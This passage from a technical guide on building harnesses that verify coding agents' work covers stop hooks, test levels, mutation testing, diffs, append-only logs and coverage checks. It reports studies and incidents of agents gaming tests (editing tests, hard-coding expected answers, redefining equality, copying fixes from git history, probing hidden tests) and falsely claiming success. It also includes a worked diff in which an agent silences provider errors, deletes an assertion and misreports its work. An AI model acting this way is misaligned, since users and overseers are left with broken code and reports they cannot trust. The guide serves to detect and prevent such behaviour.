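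The percentages from the same experiment imply that the full agent claimed success 34 times and was right 31 times, while the agent without the check claimed success 27 times and was right 24 times. Both made three false claims. The check seems to have helped the agent finish more tasks, but these numbers don't show that it made a claim much more trustworthy. The agent also claimed success less often without the check, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Each version ran only once, so chance may explain part of this.

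A weak model is also poor at judging results. With GPT-5-nano, AnalysisAgent's self-validated rate was still 23 points above its verified rate, even though every claim had passed the check.

The study has other limits. The team built both the benchmark and the winning agent, and one person did most of the verification. The self-validated rates are averages of three runs while the verified rates come from one, so a verified rate can exceed the self-validated rate. With GPT-5-nano, for example, ExecutionAgent, another design in the study, had a verified rate of 40% and a self-validated rate of 30%. The smaller gaps in the table could therefore be noise, but the gaps for Mini-SWE-Agent with the first three models are far too large for that.

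### Four ways to end a run

Criteria help only if the harness checks them before the run ends. A basic loop ends the run at the first message without a tool call, which works as long as the model keeps calling tools until the job is finished. Arize, a company that sells software for testing and monitoring agents, found in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT models often announced an action in one message and carried it out in the next. A basic loop would stop after the announcement, before the model had carried out the action.

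The second way is to give the model a finish tool. The run can end normally only when the model calls this tool, and the harness then runs its checks. If a check fails, the model gets the result and continues working. Even without the checks, the tool is useful because it lets the harness distinguish a claim that the work is done from a message that only ends the model's turn, such as a question to the user.

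A hook can do the same without requiring the model to learn a new tool. The harness runs this code when the agent tries to stop, and the code can refuse the stop and send the agent back with a reason. Prabaker and Wilson describe a Claude Code plugin that refuses until the agent gives an agreed statement of completion or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Such a hook makes the agent work longer, but it still relies on the agent's own claim that the work is done. For the refund endpoint, the hook should run the five criteria instead.

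A hook or finish tool also has to handle a "not checked" result. If the trial environment is down, sending the agent back to work won't restore it, so the harness should retry the check once or twice, then end the run and report the criterion as not checked.

Finally, a run can end because it reaches a limit on turns, money or time. Reaching a limit doesn't indicate whether the work is half finished or complete.

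Arize compared three designs: the basic loop, a finish tool with validation, and an "adaptive" loop. The adaptive loop searches the last 300 characters of a message for announcements like "I'll now write" and tells the model to continue if little text follows. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B) did 13 tasks in each design, for a total of 117 runs.

All 117 runs ended normally. The adaptive loop caught two false finishes, both by GPT-4o. In one, the model said it would write a fun fact based on its earlier calculations, then stopped without writing it. Of the nine runs per design that Arize graded for correctness, the basic loop got three right and the other two designs got four each. The adaptive loop used 6% more tokens than the basic loop, and the finish tool used 12% more.

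Arize recommends the adaptive loop as the default, but a difference of one correct run in nine is too small to support that. Arize also sells testing tools, so it has an interest in the post's broader advice to test harnesses more. Builders can learn more from the finish tool result, where the tool accepted five wrong answers out of nine. Requiring the model to call a tool before stopping achieves little if the checks behind the tool are weak. The adaptive loop has a similar limit. It checks for work that the model has announced but not done, so it wouldn't catch a false claim that the work is finished.

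### What to print when the budget runs out

kexizeroing, in *Harness engineering guide*, reproduces a popular kind of script that starts a coding agent again and again, up to a set number of times. If the agent's output contains an agreed completion phrase, the script prints that the work is complete and exits. If the rounds run out first, it prints nothing further. The last thing on the screen is then the agent's own summary of its latest feature, which may well sound cheerful. The exit code, the number that tells other programs whether a script succeeded, is zero in both cases, and zero means success. A person who looks at the screen the next morning, or a program that starts the next job, could easily take the stopped run for a finished one.

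A better harness runs the acceptance criteria one last time after the limit. This usually costs little, because the commands don't need the model. It then prints the outcome above anything the agent wrote, for example:

```
STOPPED, NOT FINISHED: reached the limit of 40 turns
Failed:       1 partial refund (provider holds no refund)
Not checked:  2 database record, 3 over-refund (no refund to test)
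Passed:       4 full refund, 5 old tests
Saved work:   last commit 14:02, two files changed since
```

The script should also exit with a code other than zero, so that whatever runs next doesn't treat the job as complete.

Running the criteria at the end can also reveal finished work that the agent never reported as complete. In one run that Bouzenia and colleagues examined, an agent produced the correct analysis but concluded from an out-of-date status message that its environment had failed, and the run was recorded as a failure.

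The printout should name the limit because people otherwise tend to blame the model. In Arize's first tests, Claude failed two of the three longest tasks in every design, and the author had drafted an article about the failures. The tasks had 10 to 15 parts, and the harness allowed 15 rounds. With a higher limit, the failures disappeared.

Bouzenia and colleagues counted every run that hit a limit as failed, which is fair for a benchmark. Someone who has to continue the work needs more detail, because they can't tell from "failed" whether to start again or raise the limit.

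### Context anxiety and resets

Anthropic uses "context anxiety" to mean a model's tendency to wrap up work early as it nears what it takes to be the end of its context window. The tendency is strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term describes the behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

After compaction, in which the harness summarises older parts of the conversation, the same agent carried on with a shorter history and could still rush to finish. Anthropic used context resets instead. The harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a handoff note that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

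Resets make the harness more complicated and slower, and they use more tokens. The new agent also starts with only the information in the files. This can lead to the other early finish Anthropic saw, in which a new session finds a partly built application and declares it done. A harness that uses resets therefore also needs something like the feature list.

Opus 4.5 no longer needed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" on that model, and the engineer who ran the experiments dropped them and went back to one continuous session with compaction. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The two written accounts agree and are probably right, but the talk's different account is a good reason not to rely on a model's name when deciding whether to use resets.

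A builder can test the effect of resets by running the same few long jobs with and without them and counting how many criteria have passed when the agent first claims to be done. It is best to change nothing else at the same time. The engineer at Anthropic cut several parts of a harness at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which part had mattered, so he went back to removing one at a time.

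The written criteria are still worth keeping in a harness that no longer uses resets, because the harness reads them from a file at the end of the run and doesn't rely on the model's memory.

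## Tests that tell finished code from unfinished code

Tests settle most acceptance criteria for a coding job. A test is a short program that runs some code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value. A pass shows that the code produced the expected value for those inputs under the test's conditions, but the expected value may be wrong, and the conditions may not resemble the real ones.

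Both problems occur in the refund case. The payment provider requires amounts in whole cents, so a $12.50 refund should be sent as 1250, but the agent's code sends 12.50. The agent mistakenly used dollars in both the code and its new test, so the test also checks for 12.50. The test passes because it runs against the stand-in provider, or mock, which accepts everything and so doesn't expose the mistake.

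### What each level of testing misses

Developers usually start with the cheapest checks and work up to the expensive ones. For the refund endpoint there are four levels.

| Level | What happens | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | A tool reads the code without running it and confirms that each value is of the right kind | Text where the provider expects a number | Dollars in place of cents, since both are numbers |
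| Unit test | One function runs with a mock provider | Wrong arithmetic in the refund limit | Any request that the mock accepts and the real provider rejects |
| Integration test | The endpoint runs against the provider's trial environment and a real database | Dollars in place of cents | A refund button on the shop's website that never calls the endpoint |
| End-to-end test | A script clicks the button as staff would, then looks for the refund in both places | The disconnected button | Cases nobody tried, such as two employees refunding one order at the same moment |

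A team can sometimes catch an error with a faster check. For example, if the code defines a separate type for cents, the type check will reject an amount in dollars.

In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, describe asking an agent to build a server compatible with Redis, a widely used database. Within a few hours the agent had a version that compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that differed from Redis's. The engineers added levels of testing one at a time, first running a very simple data store alongside the server and comparing the two after every operation. This caught basic errors but not those that depend on timing, so they added a simulation that injects faults, such as a disk failing at a bad moment.

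In a second project, the simulation showed that the program removed data from memory before safely writing it to disk. If the disk failed in between, the data was lost. A unit test would be unlikely to trigger a disk failure at that moment. Each simulated run takes about five seconds, and the agent can replay a failing run exactly.

Keles and colleagues estimate that stating the rules precisely enough to check takes two to three times the effort of writing the code. They are describing their own company's projects, and they don't compare their results with those of a team that relied on ordinary code review. A refund endpoint probably doesn't need a simulation of this kind, but it needs at least one test against the real provider's trial environment.

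### Fail, pass, fail again

A new test can pass for reasons that have nothing to do with the fix. Three runs will expose most tests of that sort.

1. Run the new test on the old code. It must fail, and for the reason that the bug would predict.
2. Run it on the new code. It must pass.
3. Break the fix on purpose and run it once more. It must fail again.

Suppose the old endpoint contacted the provider only for full refunds but returned "refunded" for partial ones too. A test that checks only for "refunded" passes on the old code, so the first run shows that the test can't distinguish the old code from a working version. If a test does fail on the old code, the reason matters, because it may have failed only by calling a function that the old code doesn't have, which isn't evidence about refunds.

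SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug fixes in open-source projects, uses the first two runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, as well as regression tests that pass both times, which confirm that the fix broke nothing else. A harness can do the same by taking the last commit before the agent started and adding only the new test file.

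The third run is useful because the agent may have changed fifty lines, and the first run doesn't show which of them the test depends on. Mutation testing automates the third run. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Here is a simplified refund function with the unit corrected. The order stores its amounts in cents.

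```python
def refund(order, dollars):
    cents = round(dollars * 100)
    if cents > order.paid - order.refunded:
        return "refused"
    provider.refund(order.id, cents)
    order.refunded += cents
    return "refunded"
```

Three quick tests follow the endpoint's acceptance criteria, using a mock that records amounts. Orders A and B each cost $40. A $12.50 refund on order A must reach the mock as 1250, and the function must then refuse another $30 refund on that order. A $40 refund on order B must reach the mock as 4000.

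| Deliberate error | Result | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out `* 100` | The mock receives 12 | Yes |
| Change `>` to `>=` | The function refuses the full refund on order B | Yes |
| Leave out `- order.refunded` | The function accepts the extra $30 on order A | Yes |
| Delete the call to the provider | The mock receives nothing | Yes |
| Change `+=` to `=` | All three tests pass | No |

The tests catch four of the five mutants, so the mutation score is 80%. A test that only checked whether the first request returned "refunded" would score 0%.

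The uncaught mutant replaces `+=` with `=`, so the order keeps only its latest refund. If a customer gets $12.50 back twice and then asks for $20, the correct function rejects the third refund because only $15 is left. The mutant calculates that $27.50 is left and pays. The tests don't cover this case, and neither do the five acceptance criteria, none of which makes two successful refunds on one order. Adding a test for it brings the mutation score to 100%.

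Even a perfect mutation score would not have exposed the agent's original mistake. If the code and the tests both use dollars, the tests can catch every mutant while the real provider rejects every request. The score measures whether the tests detect changes in the code, so someone still has to check the expected values against the provider. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. Since every mutant needs its own test run, it makes sense to mutate only the lines the agent changed.

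### Tests the agent can see or edit

An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes them without doing the job. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by adapting mutation testing to alter the tests instead of the code. It used tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. One version of each task changed a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. The other version kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it.

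The team instructed agents to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team ran each altered test on the original human fix and on the untouched code, and discarded the test if either passed.

The leading models of 2025 often cheated on the larger tasks. GPT-5 cheated on roughly half or three quarters of them, depending on the version of the tasks, but only rarely on the short problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true, or counted the calls to a function and changed its answer on a later call. Protecting the test files prevents agents from editing the tests but doesn't stop the other methods.

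Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the cheating.

| Measure | Effect on cheating | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Agents also solve fewer of the ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Falls most for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests | Code that recognises the test's input still works |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% on short problems | GPT-5 falls only from 66% to 54% on larger tasks |
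| Let the agent report a conflict and stop | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Allow one submission instead of ten | The average over all models falls from 38% to 33% | Success on the ordinary tasks falls from 83% to 80% |

An agent can hardly guess an altered value it has never seen, so the result for hidden tests is close to inevitable and doesn't show that hiding tests makes an agent more honest.

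### Results for models from 2026

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told the agent to implement the specification without modifying the test file, but they also told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They ran each model 120 times.

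| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs with a clear explanation to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the cheating runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. Many agents then reported that all tests passed, which was true. This kind of cheating is hard to detect because the report, the test results and the log of tool calls all agree. In one run, Gemini wrote a correct search algorithm and added a line that returned the wrong answer for the one input where the test required it. Trying other inputs would not have revealed that line, though a person reading the code would probably have noticed it.

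Adding an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test ended the cheating in all 280 further runs, across all seven models. Such a line is easy to add to any coding agent's standing instructions. But Ozer and Nti designed that experiment after seeing their main results, and functions that check for palindromes are far simpler than most real work. Stricter wording did much less for GPT-5 on the larger tasks of 2025. It isn't clear whether the newer models or the easier tasks explain the difference.

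Despite the Claude results above, Claude models do sometimes game tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a different set of impossible coding problems, that model gamed the tests at a rate of 37.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 45%. With a prompt discouraging such hacks, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5%.

It is also debatable whether all of this is cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that contradictory tests can leave an agent unsure what the user wants, and that some agents make a repair and disclose it. Kimi K3 often explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, which a user might accept. The 120 Gemini runs are harder to defend because none of them included a clear explanation.

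Phan and colleagues avoided visibly broken tasks. In their software category, the agent has to fix a bug from its description, but the project's git history contains the finished fix. Looking for that fix counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol didn't look for it in any task, but Kimi K3 did in 53% of them. GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate still averaged 72% across all ten categories, which included photo location and board games, so an agent's honesty in one kind of work is weak evidence that it won't cheat in another. Builders who test an agent on old bugs should delete the later commits before it starts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped a coding test from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

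### Keeping some tests hidden

Hiding every test makes agents worse at honest work, so a compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. For a database, the visible tests cover features one at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combine the same features in one query, as a real user would, and add no requirements beyond the specification.

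Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model, but often scored far lower on the hidden tests. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. In an extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the known test inputs in a table.

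Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but connects them incorrectly will also score lower on the hidden tests. Task size also explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The cause makes little difference for a completion gate, though, because either way the database doesn't work and the visible tests don't reveal it.

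Hidden tests for the refund endpoint could combine a partial refund with a later refund of the remainder. The amounts should also change on each run, so that code that only handles $12.50 won't pass. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a study of Claude Code that scored its programs in a similar way. A harness compiled each program and compared its results with a reference on newly generated random inputs, and the agent's account of its work didn't count towards the score.

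The hidden tests must be out of the agent's reach, and leaving them out of the prompt is not enough. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on its standard agent harness. In some attempts, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. A harness that sends the agent detailed results after every attempt also gradually reveals the tests. Running them on a separate machine after the agent has stopped is safer.

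### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human experts had already screened. The audit covered the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, since the audit selected hard problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the problems it didn't cover may also have flaws.

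The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the description didn't cover. In one problem from sympy, a mathematics library, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

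Passing such a test can itself be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as described. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some of these flaws let an agent pass with an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that check too little.

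A test that rejects correct work can push an agent towards gaming it. Suppose the shop's old test suite still checks that a partial refund never contacts the provider, a rule left over from when staff paid partial refunds by hand. A correct fix will fail this test. The fifth acceptance criterion requires every old test to pass unaltered, so the completion gate rejects the fix and sends the agent back to work. The shop's owner has unintentionally set up an ImpossibleBench task, because the agent can pass the gate only by cheating, for example by adding a line that skips the provider for the test's order number.

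The experiments give some support to this account. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated slightly more when they could keep resubmitting after a failure. Among the three models that cheated in the main part of Ozer and Nti's study, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when agents were told in the prompt that they had failed repeatedly, though this comparison was also unplanned. None of these studies measured how often a flawed test in an ordinary project leads an agent to cheat.

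The harness should therefore let the agent dispute a test. When it does, the run ends with the criterion marked as failed, and a person decides whether the code or the test is wrong. Some agents may use this option to escape difficult work, but in ImpossibleBench it reduced success on the ordinary tasks only a little. If the person corrects the test, the corrected version should go through the same three runs as any new test.

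### Rerunning the work and demanding fresh output

Even an agent that honestly tries to test its work may test the wrong thing. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 published research papers with their code, and a new virtual machine for each. For each paper, the agent had to install everything that one of the experiments needed and write a short file describing the setup and stating whether it had succeeded.

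After the agent stopped, a hidden verifier ran a small version of the experiment and checked the output in two stages. The first stage looked for general errors, such as missing packages, failed compilation or a crash. The second checked for results specific to that paper. The five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. Of those failures, 99 (54.7%) passed the first stage and failed only the second.

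In 102 of the failed runs, the agent chose to stop rather than running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed success in all 32 of the failed runs they chose to stop. Each time, they had first run a real program or script from the paper, but that check was weaker than the task required or tested something else.

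One paper presents AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The verifier instead ran the paper's training script on 64 examples for three steps, a test that takes a few minutes. The script stopped immediately because it needs another package, which the agent had not installed.

The instruction to run "a simple test" may have contributed to this. All the runs used the same harness, so the failure rates could differ in another. But an agent's own quick test was a poor substitute for running the experiment.

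For AdaLoRA, the verifier accepts only non-empty files created during its own run, so an old results file doesn't count. The files must include one that the program writes only if the central part of the method has run. For every task, Wang and colleagues also confirmed that a working installation, built from scratch by their own script, passed the verifier. This guards against the kind of flaw OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests.

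The refund check can work the same way. The harness creates a new order and requests a partial refund of an amount it picks at random. It accepts only a refund that the provider recorded after the check began, so refunds left over from the agent's own experiments don't count. Before relying on the check, the builder should issue one refund by hand through the provider's trial website and confirm that the harness can find it.

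## Comparing the agent's report with diffs and logs

Even good tests don't show every file the agent changed or whether it took the steps it describes. A reviewer can check the agent's account of its changes against a diff, and its account of its steps against an event log.

### Reading a diff against a claim

Suppose the provider's trial environment has rejected the partial refunds. The shop's owner asks the agent to fix this and to store the provider's refund number with each refund, as the second acceptance criterion requires. The agent reports: "Partial refunds now work. I added handling for provider errors, the shop stores each refund number, and all tests pass." This is the diff, slightly shortened:

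```diff
--- a/shop/settings.py
+++ b/shop/settings.py
-PROVIDER_TIMEOUT = 10
+PROVIDER_TIMEOUT = 60
--- a/shop/refunds.py
+++ b/shop/refunds.py
     if dollars > order.paid - order.refunded:
         return "refused"
-    provider.refund(order.id, dollars)
+    try:
+        provider.refund(order.id, dollars)
+    except ProviderError:
+        pass  # provider may be temporarily unavailable
     order.refunded += dollars
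     return "refunded"
--- a/tests/test_refunds.py
+++ b/tests/test_refunds.py
     assert refund(order, 12.50) == "refunded"
-    assert len(provider.refunds(order.id)) == 1
```

A reviewer can check it in this order.

1. Look for changed files that the task didn't call for. Here that is `settings.py`, where the agent raised a timeout from 10 to 60 seconds. The setting applies to every payment, so a customer at the checkout could now wait a minute before seeing an error. The report doesn't mention it.
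2. Look for files that the task called for and the agent left alone. The shop writes its refund records in `records.py`, which isn't in the diff, and no line elsewhere mentions a refund number. The claim about refund numbers is therefore false. A missing file is easy to overlook, so it helps to write down the expected files before opening the diff.
3. Look for tests that the agent removed, skipped or loosened. It deleted the line that checked whether the provider held a refund, and the remaining line only checks the endpoint's reply. A wider tolerance or a changed expected value can do the same damage. So can a new name, because pytest, a common test runner for Python, by default runs only functions whose names begin with "test". Comparing the number of tests that ran before and after the work will catch that.
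4. Look for errors that the code catches and ignores. In this diff, `except ProviderError: pass` tells the program to carry on as if the provider had accepted the refund. In other code, the same fault may appear as an empty `catch` block, `|| true` after a shell command, or a function that returns an empty list when a request fails.

The agent's statement that all tests pass is true, but the provider still receives 12.50 where it expects 1250, and it still rejects the request. The code now ignores the rejection, adds $12.50 to the order's refunded total and returns "refunded". Staff, who saw an error before the change, now see a success. If the customer complains and staff try to refund the whole $40, the endpoint rejects the refund because its own total leaves only $27.50.

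The diff has to start from the last commit before the agent's work, or it will leave out everything the agent has already committed. New files that git isn't tracking yet need a separate check, because a plain `git diff` omits them.

A diff doesn't show whether the code runs. It can be full of new functions that nothing calls, as in the conversion Greenblatt described. It also covers only the files that git tracks. If the agent issued a refund in the provider's live account while testing, changed the database, or installed a package that makes the tests pass only on the agent's machine, the diff won't show it.

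### Read-back and the Gemini CLI file loss

The harness needs to check effects outside the repository by reading the resulting state. After the agent moves files, for example, the harness lists the source and destination folders in a separate request. The reply to the original command is weaker evidence because it shows only how a program responded to the request.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a July 2025 case in which a read-back would have saved a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead. According to that account, each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

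The details come from Gupta's own analysis. He describes himself as a curious product manager and not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a Mashable report.

Listing the parent folder after the first command would have shown that the new folder wasn't there. The first move only renamed one file, so Gupta had still lost nothing at that point. The agent acknowledged the failure only after Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked it to undo the move.

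A read-back can't restore data that an action has already destroyed. Willison (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common case, the agent had full access and no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can touch. It tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. To prevent errors like this, the harness needs to isolate the agent or check commands before they run.

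### Edits that land in the wrong place

File edits can also fail without raising an error. Suppose an agent reads the refund code and decides to replace line 14, but first adds a line at the top of the file. The old line 13 is now line 14, so the edit overwrites the wrong line, and the tool still reports success.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how edit formats behave when a file has changed since the agent read it. The experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, and then simulated changes to the file, such as shifted lines or altered indentation. Each attempt could succeed, fail visibly, or fail silently by changing the wrong place without an error.

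| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Visible failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search and replace | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Search and replace, accepting near matches | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 38–54% | 46–62% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

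When lines shifted by one, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that replace a whole function by name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

Near matching has the best results in the table, but its silent failure rate rose to 39% when one edit changed several separate places. Exact search and replace is safe only if the tool rejects edits whose quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the tool change the first match instead, about 2% of the edits failed silently.

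Althoubi also built a stricter tool that accepts a near match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single-place edits in changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary near matching. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile, since the agent can reread the file and try again after a visible failure. Exact matching is simpler and needs no tuning, so it seems the better default for most harnesses.

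The 99.1% applies only once the file has shifted, so it is not the rate at which line-number edits fail in everyday use. Althoubi created the shifts artificially and tried only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid.

A harness can show the agent a diff after every edit so that the agent can check what changed. Automatic rollback doesn't catch silent failures, because it restores the old files only after an error and a silent failure raises none. Althoubi suggests a similar check before file operations, to confirm that the path exists. That check would have stopped Gemini CLI at its first file move.

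### Three records of the same work

A long run usually leaves three records, and they are not equally good evidence.

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress notes | The agent | What the agent planned and why | Whether any of it happened |
| Event log | The harness | Each tool call, its time and how it ended | Whether the result is right |
| Version history | Git, whenever someone commits | How the project's files changed | Reading, test runs, failed attempts and effects elsewhere |

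The progress file in Anthropic's November 2025 harness belongs in the first row and has the same weakness as a final report, since the agent writes both. Version history is also partly the agent's work, because git computes the changes but the agent writes the commit messages.

Each field in an event log entry should help someone test a claim. Here is one entry from the refund job.

| Field | Example | A claim it can test |
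|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | "I ran the tests after my last edit" |
| Call | Shell command | "I checked this by running the code" |
| Arguments | `pytest tests/test_refunds.py` | "I ran the full test suite" |
| Exit status | 1 | "All tests pass" |
| Hash of the output | `9f2c…` | "The test run printed these results" |
| Version | `a41d9e7` | "The tests passed on the code I delivered" |

A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The harness should store the full output as well as its hash, because the output can't be recovered from the hash. A commit number doesn't fully identify the version of the code if the agent has uncommitted edits, so the harness should also record a hash of the working files.

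If an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to see only the last five lines, the shell normally returns the exit status of `tail`, which is zero even when tests fail. The harness can prevent this by setting the shell option `pipefail`.

The log should be append-only, so that the harness can add entries but nothing can change or delete old ones. It should also be stored on another machine or under an account the agent can't use. If the log is in the agent's working folder, the agent might delete it while tidying up, even without bad intentions.

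Hashes can also expose tampering. *Soei* (2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later hash. The chain isn't enough on its own, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the hashes. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a chain that looks valid.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) separately checks whether the log's hash chain is consistent, whether its latest hash matches a copy kept elsewhere, and whether the log contains every attempt reported in the run's receipt. If the program can't perform one of these checks, it returns an error code, so missing evidence never counts as a pass. The harness has to remove passwords and other secrets before it writes an entry, because removing them from the chain later would look like tampering.

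### Anthropic's session log

Anthropic uses an append-only log in Managed Agents, its hosted service for long jobs. In the first version, the log, the harness and the agent's working environment shared one container, a self-contained unit for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could watch a stream of events from outside, but they couldn't tell from it whether the harness had a bug, the network had lost a packet or the container had failed.

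Anthropic then separated the harness, the working environment and the session log. The harness calls the working environment as it would any other tool, and it records each event in the session log with the `emitEvent` function. If the harness crashes, `wake` starts a new one, which fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event.

The log is also separate from the model's context window, so the original messages remain in the log after compaction removes them from the window. The harness can retrieve any stretch of events with `getEvents`, for instance to give the model those that led up to a particular action.

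Anthropic designed this separation for recovery and flexibility, and does not report an effect on false claims. The separation is still useful for checking those claims, because at the end of a two-day job a completion gate can look up a test run from the first morning that is no longer in the agent's context.

### Attaching a coverage statement

A log also shows how much the agent read. If the owner asks for a review of all 48 files in the shop's payment code, the harness should use the log to count how many the agent read, because OverclaimBench showed that an agent's own account of its coverage can be unreliable.

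```python
in_scope = set(files_at_start)      # 48 paths, listed by the harness
opened = {e.path for e in log
          if e.call == "read_file" and e.exit_status == 0}
covered = in_scope & opened
missed = sorted(in_scope - opened)
print(f"{len(covered)} of {len(in_scope)} files opened")
print("Not opened:", missed)
```

The harness has to supply the list of files before the work starts, because an agent that supplies it at the end may list only the files it happened to read. The paths also need a common form, because `./shop/refunds.py` and `shop/refunds.py` are the same file.

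This short version misses files that the agent read with a shell command such as `cat`, and those that a subagent opened. A more thorough program can look for each file's text in the output of every tool, as OverclaimBench did. It can also count lines, since an agent that reads the first ten lines of a file has technically opened it. The harness then places the result above the agent's text:

```
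Coverage, from the event log: 31 of 48 files opened, 24 in full
Not opened: shop/payouts.py, shop/currency.py and 15 others
```

The owner can now decide whether the 17 missing files matter, regardless of what the agent reported. The harness could also send the list back to the agent with an instruction to continue.

### Linking claims to evidence

A report may contain twenty claims, each based on different entries in a log of thousands, so a single coverage number can't show which evidence supports which claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and maps each claim to its evidence.

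The lowest layer contains the recorded messages, tool calls and results. The program extracts these by fixed rules and notes any part of the transcript it doesn't recognise, so gaps are visible. A language model then groups the records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases such as inspecting, editing and validating. The model also adds labelled links showing, for example, that a script "produces" a table, a test run "checks" a changed file, or a result "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start with a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

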